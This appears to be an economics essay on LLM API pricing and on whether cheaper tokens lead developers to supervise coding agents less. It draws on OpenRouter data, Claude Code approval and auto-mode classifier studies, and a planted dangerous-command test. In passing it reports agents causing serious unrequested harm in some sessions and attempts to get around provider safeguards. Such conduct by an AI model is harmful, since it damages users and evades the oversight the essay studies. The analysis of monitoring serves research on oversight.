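Price changes on individual models are too rare to reveal much about demand. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, followed 53 models for 27 weeks and found that changes over time made up only 0.02% of the variation in their prices. He therefore grouped the models into 20 products, such as one company's cheaper models, and estimated an elasticity of 0.78 from changes in each group's average price. But that average also falls when customers move to a cheaper model in the same group, even if no seller cuts prices. The estimate also assumes that OpenRouter covers half the market, and it rises to 1.10 if the share is two-thirds.

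*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates the elasticity in several ways. The table compares its results with the other estimates.

| Study | What it uses | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same open model | 1.11 |
| Lisk | Average prices of groups of models | 0.78 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models with different prices, adjusted for capability | About 0.7 |
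| Zhang and colleagues | Usage after a closed model's price changed | About 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sellers' estimated profit margins | About 1.4 to 1.9 |

The 0.7 estimate is probably too low. Expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Sellers' pricing also suggests a higher figure. With an elasticity of 0.7, a seller that raised its price by 10% would lose 7% of its volume but earn about 2% more revenue while processing fewer tokens. A company trying to maximise profit would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive. But AI companies may be keeping prices low to attract customers, so their pricing isn't firm evidence of a higher elasticity.

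All these figures include customers who switch between products, so the elasticity of total demand is probably lower. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning usage changes by a smaller percentage than price does. It found that hobbyists and some developers readily switch to cheaper models, while companies pay high prices for important work.

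A coding agent's price is often small compared with the value of its work. If an engineer costs a dollar a minute, the $4.48 example run on Claude Opus 5.5 pays for itself if it saves the engineer about four and a half minutes. A 10% price rise adds 45 cents, or 27 seconds of the engineer's time. Few companies would stop using the agent over that, but a company that runs it a million times a year on low-value tasks might.

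Capability seems to affect the choice of model much more than price does. Zhang and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one measure of capability and found that a gain of one standard deviation, roughly what the best models gained in a year, multiplied a model's share of tokens by about 15. Under their lowest estimate of how strongly demand responds to price, a seller would have to cut its price by 98% to get the same effect. Under the highest estimate they derived from profit margins, the cut would have to be 77%.

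It is difficult to tell what falling prices have done to demand, because developers who move to a new model get a lower price for the same capability and usually a more capable agent too. The price of a given level of capability has fallen by about 71% a year, mostly because companies released better models rather than cutting the prices of old ones. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, as many of them moved to more capable models instead of taking the full saving.

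### The GPT-5.6 discount

A discount in 2026 gave clearer evidence of how developers respond to a price cut. From July 27 to August 14, developers using OpenRouter got 50% off two of OpenAI's newest models, the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The most capable model in the family, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at full price.

OpenAI also cut its own prices during the promotion. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that from July 30 Luna would cost about 80% less and Terra 20% less. Luna's new list price was 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The promotional discount halved both models' new prices, so for 16 of the promotion's 19 days, customers paid about 90% less than the launch price for Luna and 60% less for Terra.

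The table compares the promotion with the weeks before it, using token figures from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The spending column is a rough calculation that applies the lower prices to the whole promotion.

| Model | Price compared with launch | Daily tokens | Daily spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | About 1.4 times |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | About 2.2 times |
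| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | About 1.1 times |

These changes imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. The elasticities are high partly because both models were new and together accounted for only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens before the promotion. A well-known model with millions of regular users couldn't grow as easily. The promotion probably also attracted attention that an ordinary price cut wouldn't.

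All three models launched on July 9, so the "before" period covers their first weeks on sale, when usage often grows quickly. Sol's slow growth over the same period suggests that this early growth wasn't the main reason for the jump, although the discount may have led some customers to choose Terra or Luna over Sol. Sol's usage also jumped immediately when it got its own 50% discount on August 17, which is further evidence that the discounts caused most of the increase.

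Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain in share came from rivals. But total usage was growing, so most rivals still processed more tokens than before. Some of Terra and Luna's new traffic could have been work developers hadn't previously given to a model. The share figures don't show how much of the traffic was new work and how much moved from rivals.

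New models don't always take customers from rivals, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seemed to expand the market. It was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app, and quickly gained a very large share of tokens with no visible fall in the use of other leading models. This is a strong hint that a very low price can create new agent work, but xAI also promoted the model heavily through coding apps.

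OpenRouter's post doesn't say what customers did with the extra Luna and Terra tokens. OpenAI suggested that its lower prices could make it worthwhile to analyse large numbers of documents or classify customer conversations. A company could do either without an agent, by sending each document or conversation to the model once.

### What happened when the discount ended

When the promotion ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled on OpenRouter, though they stayed below their launch prices because OpenAI's own cuts were permanent. Average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the promotion, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that developers buy more when prices rise.

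In a post on X, OpenRouter (2026) said the increase was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Most customers had stopped using the two models, at least for the moment. Of the more than 100,000 who used either model during the promotion, about 32% used one again in the six days after it, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Those 100,000 include people who had tried the models before the promotion, so the 32% isn't a retention rate for new users. Six days is also too short to tell whether a customer who runs a job once a month has left.

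A few large customers can make total usage a poor measure of how most developers respond to prices. If one company starts running a million agents, total usage may rise even while thousands of small developers cut back.

Usage has also grown much faster than falling prices can explain. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, about 46 times as many. If the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% over that year, the price drop alone would explain the increase only if elasticity were about 3, well above any estimate in the table. Better models, new kinds of agents and OpenRouter's growing popularity must account for much of the rest.

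Large customers also compare each price with those of competing products. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was winning a growing share of tokens on price, and quoted an analyst who said "prices are relative to the other products available on the market". A developer may respond strongly when one company cuts its prices but much less when every company does so at once.

### Why developers paid more for closed models

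In 2025, many developers chose closed models even though open ones cost far less. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were nearly 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models processed only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January and again in December, after peaking at 45% in August. (The paper's introduction puts their share "consistently below 30%", which doesn't match its own chart.)

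Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimated that OpenRouter customers could have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025 by moving that work to the open model, or 57% to 80% of everything they spent on the platform.

Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate of the possible saving across the whole market is $24.8 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. This is a large extrapolation from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. It also counts the whole price difference between closed and open models as a possible saving, even where a customer had a good reason to pay it. An open model might do well on benchmarks but fail with a company's own tools, and a company may not want to retest an agent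 that already works. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that switching costs, trust and worries about foreign models could explain some customers' choices.

Lisk found that customers were much more likely to switch between two open models, or between two closed ones, than between an open model and a closed one. When a large product's price rose by 10%, usage of a typical large product of the same kind rose by about 1.3%, while usage of one of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%.

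Open models became much more popular in 2026. In August, they processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). On OpenRouter, their share rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026) by SnipVote, which publishes AI-written news summaries. The 71.7% figure is plausible because the investor Tunguz had found a similar share, 69.1%, in June.

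A growing price gap doesn't seem to have caused this change. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models cost about 5.6 times as much as open ones and that the gap had not measurably changed since 2023. The estimate of that trend is imprecise, and the gap could have been nearly doubling each year. But at the elasticities above, even a doubled gap wouldn't explain the roughly sevenfold rise in the ratio of open to closed tokens. Open models probably became good enough for more tasks, so their low prices started to matter to more developers.

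These token shares exaggerate how much business closed models have lost. SnipVote puts the price of open models at about a quarter that of closed ones. At that ratio, closed models would still account for about 61% of spending on OpenRouter while processing 28% of the tokens.

### Do cheaper tokens change how agents work?

These studies show that developers buy more of a model when its price falls and sometimes switch models to save money. None of them has data on how developers build or supervise their agents.

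Zhang and colleagues tested whether price affected the number of tokens in each request to a model, which usually rises as a run gets longer. They couldn't tell whether lower prices increased or decreased that number. In one estimate, a 1% lower price was associated with 0.12% more tokens per request, and in another with 0.19% fewer. More capable models attract more complex work, which makes the effect of price hard to isolate.

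Coding agents on OpenRouter averaged 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. If their runs started with as much context as the example run and grew by the same amount each turn, those averages would correspond to runs of about 20 and 97 turns. But the increase could also have come from developers giving agents longer instructions or shortening the agents' histories less often.

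Falling prices probably explain little of this increase. If prices fell 71% a year, the price of a given level of capability would have roughly halved between March and October. If each 1% drop in price added 0.12% more tokens per request, the average request would have grown by about 9%, but it nearly tripled. This comparison is rough because the estimate comes from differences in models' list prices and may miss the effect of cheaper cache reads, which matter most in long runs.

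A rise in total tokens is no better a measure of supervision. A team would double its input tokens either by having GPT-6 Luna reread the example run's transcript after every turn or by running twice as many agents and checking none of them.

OpenRouter could learn more by comparing how its customers' agents ran before, during and after the GPT-5.6 discount. Its records might show whether runs got longer, whether a second model started reading the transcripts, and whether agents paused between requests long enough for a person to answer. A slow test suite could also cause a pause, so OpenRouter would need to ask some developers whether anyone had been checking the work.

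## Are agents becoming less supervised, and is price the reason?

Anthropic and OpenAI can see more of how people supervise agents than OpenRouter can, because each runs a coding agent as well as the models behind it. Their studies show that the longest runs have become longer, and that Claude Code users are letting more actions run without approving each one. This doesn't show that agents have less oversight overall, because programs now do some of the checking. None of the studies tested whether price caused either trend.

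### Are runs getting longer?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell slightly. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too.

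So the increase occurred in only a very small share of the work. Anthropic points out that Claude Code was gaining users quickly and that new users give it less freedom, which could have hidden longer runs among established users. Time is also an imperfect measure of how much work a run involves, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) measured how many hours a day each user's Codex agents worked. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees' agents recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which requires running several at once, up nearly 88% since April 7. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by about 25% for users on business plans and 50% for individuals. These totals rise when people run more agents at once or when each agent works longer, so they are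 weak evidence of how long a single run lasts.

People who run many agents at once probably give each one less attention. In the week before June 11, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more Codex agents working simultaneously at some point. About two-thirds of outside users never had more than one working at once. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* reported that about half of Codex users had tasks running in parallel on a given day, up from under a third in mid-April, but it may count overlaps differently from these figures.

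People are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model read a sample of requests from individual users and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of users who sent at least one request for a task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Part of the increase may come from heavier use, since someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a big one. An agent may also need only 20 minutes for a task that would take a person eight hours.

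OpenRouter's data covers many more models but gives only indirect evidence about runs. *State of AI* reports that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025, and that programming went from 11% of tokens to more than half during 2025. The share of requests that ended in a tool call also grew. These trends fit a shift towards agents, which resend their history on every turn. But a developer who pastes a long file into a single question also sends a large prompt, and none of these figures shows whether anyone was supervising.

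### Is the agent choosing more of the steps?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

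Each prompt from a person led to about ten actions by Claude on average. The average was 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and eight in sessions where the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Prompts from experts led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices. An agent that takes many steps on one prompt may therefore be working for someone who knows exactly what to ask for.

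These are averages for the whole seven months, so they don't show whether Claude's share of the decisions was growing. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. This shift in the work could have changed how many steps people left to the agent, but the study didn't measure that. It also excluded runs started by scripts, where people probably make the fewest decisions.

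Anthropic's Economic Index is a recurring study of how people use the company's models. In September 2025, it classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Automation here means handing over a task instead of working through it with the model, so it would include even sorting product reviews in a batch, where the model chooses no steps.

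A later rise or fall in that percentage would be hard to interpret. The Decoder reported that by February 2026, coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share of use. The automation figure for the API could therefore change because different people were using the API, even if no developer gave an agent more freedom. This trend has the least evidence of the three.

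### Do people approve fewer actions?

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This compares people with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show a trend over time. Those who reached 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

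Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

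On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier model checks each tool call and blocks those it considers destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person" there uses it.

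Auto mode replaces human approvals with another form of oversight, and those approvals may have provided little protection. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six testers caught a command that auto mode had allowed, so using both together would have stopped 89.6%.

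The test probably exaggerates how careless people are. The testers worked in a practice environment, where deleting a database would have done no harm, and Anthropic wanted evidence for a change it was about to make. But the gap is so large that more careful users would probably still have done worse than the classifier on such obviously dangerous commands. The result is weaker evidence about subtle mistakes, such as a change to the wrong account, which a person who knows the project might spot.

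Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions may not be typical of either group.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that some of them have stopped approving each action but are still watching. From interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), identified four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Counting approvals doesn't capture most of this oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers'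 oversight starts when they configure the agent and continues through later checks.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that those who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not necessarily careful about approving actions. An engineer might read every line of a finished change but have already let the agent run a command that sent a password to another company.

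In Anthropic's snapshot of 998,481 tool calls made through its API outside Claude Code, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%). The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but it also couldn't detect reviews that took place after the agent had finished.

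### What could explain the trends besides price?

At least five other causes could produce longer runs or fewer approvals. Each predicts something that a price cut does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| More capable models | Longer runs after a release, even for people whose price didn't change |
| New defaults | A sudden change among people who never chose a setting, and little among those who did |
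| Tiredness | Less careful approvals as prompts pile up within a session |
| Growing trust | More automatic approval as each person gains experience |
| Competition for speed | Fewer approvals where delays cost most, even if tokens become more expensive |

A cut in the price of cache reads should lengthen runs most for developers who pay by the token and have long contexts. It might also discourage slow approvals, because it makes uninterrupted work cheaper but leaves the price of cache writes the same. When Anthropic cut the price on Claude Fable 5.1, the cost of the example run fell from $17.13 to $8.22. If nine approvals all came too late for a five-minute cache, the extra cost rose from $12.42 to $13.23, which increased the share they added to the bill from 73% to 161%.

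That gives a company some reason to remove checkpoints where reviewers take half an hour to answer. A programmer at the keyboard who can approve a command within seconds has no such reason, and most of the published data on approvals comes from programmers in this position.

Usage by OpenAI's own staff helps separate the effect of capability from that of price, because staff have no usage limits and Johnston and colleagues describe their usage as cheap at the margin. The median researcher's monthly output across Codex and ChatGPT grew more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the researchers' agent use at API prices has recently been doubling about once a month. Cuts in public prices can hardly explain this growth. Better models might explain it, as might the training sessions OpenAI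 held to get its staff to use Codex.

OpenAI links the move to harder tasks with Codex's improving ability to work independently for long periods. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are consistent with people correcting the agent less because it makes fewer mistakes. But Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

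Anthropic suggests that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th-percentile stretch of work lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need, not the time the agent works.

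Defaults could have the largest effect on approvals. Most users kept Claude Code's medium effort setting when Anthropic made it the default in March, and they may well do the same with auto mode. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API had to turn auto mode on themselves at first. If the default led to more automatic approval, the increase should have appeared in mid-August on the other plans and been much smaller for these two groups. Anthropic could check this, but its published figures on approvals all predate the change.

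In the same experiment, the 1,053 testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that they grew tired of the prompts. Those who reached 50 prompts may simply have been people who click quickly. But real users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval and only 3% of its requests to run a command. Tiredness may explain part of this difference, because plans come up less often, but plans are also more likely to contain something worth changing. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that its engineers were switching off permission checks entirely because they were tired of prompts.

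Trust is hard to tell apart from tiredness because both grow as people use an agent. A week's holiday should make a tired reviewer more careful again, but it shouldn't make an experienced user trust the agent less. Trust should also fall after the agent does something destructive, whereas tiredness might not. Nobody has published approval rates from before and after such an event.

Companies that compete on speed have a strong reason to drop approvals whatever tokens cost. In the example run, nine two-minute reviews use $18 of an engineer's time, about five times the cost of the run's input tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says people on business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive engineers may have been the first to adopt it. If speed is the main reason companies drop approvals, approvals should fall fastest in teams with tight deadlines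 or expensive engineers, and a lower cache price should make little difference.

### Do the price changes line up with the trends?

Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew smoothly through a large price cut. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, cost a third as much per token as Opus 4.1. If users had responded strongly and immediately to the lower price, the length of those stretches should have jumped. The smooth growth is only mild evidence against price as the reason, because many users had subscriptions and didn't pay by the token, others were using cheaper models, and some developers may have taken months to adjust.

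Most of the other known price changes came too late to be the cause. Anthropic dropped its surcharge on long prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but those models came out after January, so the change can't have caused a rise that ended that month. Agent hours among Codex users grew between April and June, before OpenAI's July price cuts. Permission rules in Claude Code were already spreading in June, before Anthropic cut the price of cache reads on Fable.

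Timing alone could be misleading because Anthropic made several changes within a few months. It raised Claude Code's weekly limits in May, stopped charging most subscribers for the auto mode classifier on August 7 and changed the default a week later. It released Fable 5.1 with cheaper cache reads on September 1 and changed the weekly limits again on September 14. If automatic approval rose between May and October, any one of these changes could look like the cause on a graph. A new model, a new default and a lower price could also reinforce one another.

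Until August 7, the small number of extra tokens that auto mode's classifier used on each tool call counted towards subscribers' limits. People who switched to auto mode between August 7 and August 13 may have done so because Anthropic had made the classifier free, while those who switched on August 14 more likely did so because of the new default. But a week is very short, and the announcement probably led some people to try auto mode.

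The effects of price are also hard to separate from those of the supply of computing power. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. More capacity lets providers lower prices, raise subscribers' limits and answer faster, and each of these could lengthen runs. Providers could also have used the capacity to run more agents, or more models that check agents, without making any run longer.

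Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents with long contexts, and that it would raise the price of the best models. If runs kept getting longer while tokens became more expensive, falling prices couldn't be the main cause of the trend toward longer runs.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could compare developers before and after one provider cuts the price of cache reads, using developers on another provider as the control group. Suppose the median run goes from 80 turns to 100 at the provider that cut its price, and from 80 to 92 at the other. The researchers would attribute 12 of the 20 extra turns to changes that both groups shared, such as better harnesses and more experience, and the other eight to the price cut. This works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the cut, so researchers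 should check that they were doing so in the months before it.

The study would need to measure the three trends separately:

- the number of turns in each run
- the share of planning decisions made by the agent
- the number of human approvals for every 100 actions that change something

Counting approvals per run would be misleading, because a longer run gives a person more actions to approve. The study should also count checks by other programs, because otherwise a team that replaced its reviewers with a classifier would look the same as one that stopped checking.

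Each developer should stay in the group they belonged to before the price cut. Some developers switch to whichever provider is cheaper, and those with long runs gain the most from cheap cache reads. If developers with long runs switched, the cheaper provider's average run would get longer even if nobody changed how they used agents. Each customer should also count once, so that a few very large customers don't determine the result, as they did with total usage after the GPT-5.6 discount.

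Anthropic's September price cut on Fable 5.1 would be a poor choice for studying whether price affects supervision, because the new price arrived with a new model. The October cut on Sonnet 5.5 looks better, since it changed the price of a model already in use. OpenAI would be the obvious control, but it introduced its 12-hour cache the same month, which makes slow approvals cheaper for its customers. Anthropic also extended auto mode to most of its apps in late October. A study of the October cut would have to leave out those apps and use several control groups, such as companies that run open models on their own computers.

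Subscribers could serve as another control. They use the same models as developers who pay by the token, and get updates on the same day, but their monthly fee doesn't fall when token prices do. If both groups' runs got longer by the same amount, price would be an unlikely cause. The comparison would be less reliable if cheaper cache reads also made a subscriber's allowance last longer.

The most convincing test would be an experiment in which a provider picks half of its API customers at random and gives them cheaper cache reads for two months, changing nothing else. A new model or default would then affect both halves equally. The provider would lose some revenue but learn how much extra use a permanent price cut would bring.

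No single organisation has all the data for the comparison between providers.

| Data | Who holds it |
| --- | --- |
| Prices paid, tokens and cache reads | Providers, and OpenRouter for the traffic it handles |
| Which requests belong to the same run | Makers of harnesses, including Anthropic for Claude Code and OpenAI for Codex |
| Approvals, interruptions and permission settings | Makers of harnesses |
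| Reviews after the run | The companies that use the agents |

The second row describes the main obstacle for agents that developers build themselves. Anthropic says it cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session. Cache records might help, since a request that reads a stored history probably continues the run that stored it. But separate runs can share the same opening text, and linking customers' requests this way would raise privacy concerns.

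Researchers outside the AI companies have a few sources of data. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) combines records from Claude Code with data from GitHub, so at least one outside firm already has information on both supervision and the resulting code. Anthropic has run a pilot that let three outside research groups study aggregate data on how people use its models. Since June, Anthropic (2026) has also broken down the API results in its Economic Index by month. Monthly data can show a large shift after a price change, but it can't separate two changes a week apart.

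Even complete approval records wouldn't show whether people read what they approved. Researchers could measure that by repeating Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment before and after the price cut, with developers working on their own projects. As in the original experiment, approving the planted command would not run it.

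## Could prices be changed to favour supervised agents?

Providers and governments could use prices to encourage supervision even if falling prices did not reduce it. Few people have proposed this in print, and most proposals to tax AI or charge more for it aim to raise revenue or save energy. The closest proposal to a charge on unattended agents is a short email, *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)* (2023), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

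### Safety terms that already exist

Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. For now, it exempts some customers, and it plans to run its automated monitoring on data stored in customers' own systems instead. A company that objects to retention could also choose Claude Opus 5, which works with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

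Anthropic also screens every request to a Fable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that flagged requests about hacking may go to Opus 4.8 and those about biology to Opus 5, both less capable than Fable models. API customers get a refusal unless they turn this switching on. The screening covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent left running unattended overnight could stop because of a web page it opened.

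According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges the normal input price for a request refused before the model writes anything if its screening flagged suspected biological harm, work on a competing model or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Refusals for suspected hacking at that stage are free. Anthropic charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in categories where it measures few false alarms. At Fable 5.2's prices, 10,000 test prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80, which most attackers could afford. Refused requests also count towards the account's rate limits, which may slow an attack more than the charge does.

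Customers get some protection from the cost of being interrupted. If a biology question on turn 50 of the example run sends the conversation from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5, the new model has to process the history from scratch, which would cost about 74 cents. AWS, which resells Anthropic's models, describes a credit that covers this kind of charge, so the customer pays only for new text.

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, only to customers it has vetted. It charges $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the rates for GPT-6 Astra. Vetting alone doesn't explain the higher price, because GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model that also requires vetting, costs the same as Astra.

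| Term | Price or condition |
| --- | --- |
| 30-day retention on Fable models | Condition |
| Less capable model for flagged requests | Condition |
| Charge for some refused requests | Price |
| Credit for processing the history again after a refusal | Price |
| Vetting for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind | Condition |
| Double rates for GPT-6 Cyber | Price, with no stated safety purpose |

None of the pricing conditions requires a customer to supervise an agent. Anthropic does have one price that depends on supervision, since it doesn't charge for the time Managed Agents spend waiting for approvals.

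### Discounts for supervised runs

A provider could extend that principle to the cache by keeping it alive without charge while the agent waits for approval. In the example run on Opus 5.5, expired caches add $5.18 when nine approvals each take 20 minutes.

Developers can already buy this protection for 66 cents with the one-hour cache, or for 86 cents by sending requests that renew the five-minute cache. At the storage price Google lists for Gemini 3 Pro, it would cost $1.62. These are selling prices, so they probably overstate what the storage costs a provider, though memory is more valuable at busy times. Anthropic would also lose the $5.18 from customers who now let their caches expire, but it would no longer have to reprocess that text.

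Anthropic can see when a Managed Agents session is waiting for approval, but it would have to rely on the developer's report if the agent ran in the developer's own harness. A developer would gain little by lying, perhaps free caching during a slow test suite, and the provider could limit the free period to an hour.

Free tokens for review models would cost about as much. Having Claude Haiku 5.5 reread the example run after every turn costs 59 cents at list prices. Anthropic set a precedent in August when it stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier in auto mode. To stop developers from passing off ordinary work as review, the provider could write the reviewer's instructions itself and limit each reply to a short verdict.

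This discount could also lead developers to use a reviewer that is too similar to the agent. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that a model checking another model may miss the same errors, so that measured oversight rises even as real oversight falls. They recommend using models with different origins to check each other. A provider is unlikely to pay for a rival's tokens, so its free reviewer would probably be a model closely related to the agent's.

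A broader option would be to charge a lower rate for any run with complete logs and approval rules for risky actions. The table compares the list-price value of these discounts with the $4.48 cost of the example run, including output.

| Discount | Value per run | Share of the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free cache during nine 20-minute pauses | $0.66 to $0.86 | 15% to 19% |
| Haiku 5.5 reviews every turn for free | $0.59 | 13% |
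| A separate Opus 5.5 reads the finished run for free | $0.88 | 20% |
| 10% off for logs and approval rules | $0.45 | 10% |

None of these discounts would pay for nine two-minute human reviews, which cost $18. Even if the provider made the whole run free, the developer would still be $13.52 short. A discount could more plausibly pay for logging and automated checks, or persuade a developer who was already close to adding a checkpoint to do so.

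Most of the discount would go to developers who already supervise their agents. Suppose 70 of every 100 runs already qualify for the 10% discount, and five more qualify because of it. The provider gives up $33.60 on the 75 runs, or $6.72 for each of the five additional supervised runs. It could reduce this waste by offering supervised accounts higher rate limits instead. Higher limits cost the provider little when chips are idle, and developers who are short of capacity may value them more than a discount of about 45 cents per run.

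A government could also share the cost. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, by Arbel and Mirit Eyal, proposes a tax credit for buying AI products certified as safe, modelled on credits for energy efficiency. Its examples of what to certify are bias mitigation and data protection, but a certificate could also require approval rules for agents.

### Approvals that nobody reads

A developer could claim a supervision discount by paying someone to click "approve". This is a serious problem because Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts even without a discount. Catalini and colleagues warn that institutional incentives often turn independent audits into "performative compliance", and they recommend adversarial testing to prevent this.

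The provider could adapt Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment to decide which accounts get the discount. Each month it would plant 20 obviously dangerous commands among the real ones, and only accounts that refused at least ten would qualify. The planted commands would not run, even if approved. A reviewer who refused 13.6% of them, the rate in the experiment, would have about a one-in-9,000 chance of qualifying. One who refused 80% would almost always qualify.

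At two minutes each, 20 planted commands a month would take up $40 of reviewers' time, so a 10% discount would be worthwhile only for developers with about 90 or more runs a month. Some developers would pass the test by putting a classifier in front of the reviewer, which is acceptable because a classifier is also a form of oversight. A larger weakness is that a reviewer can learn to spot crude test commands and still miss a payment to the wrong account.

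Logs are easier to reward fairly because an automatic log records what the agent did whether or not a reviewer was paying attention. An investigator can read the log later, but it can't stop the action.

### Charging more for unattended runs

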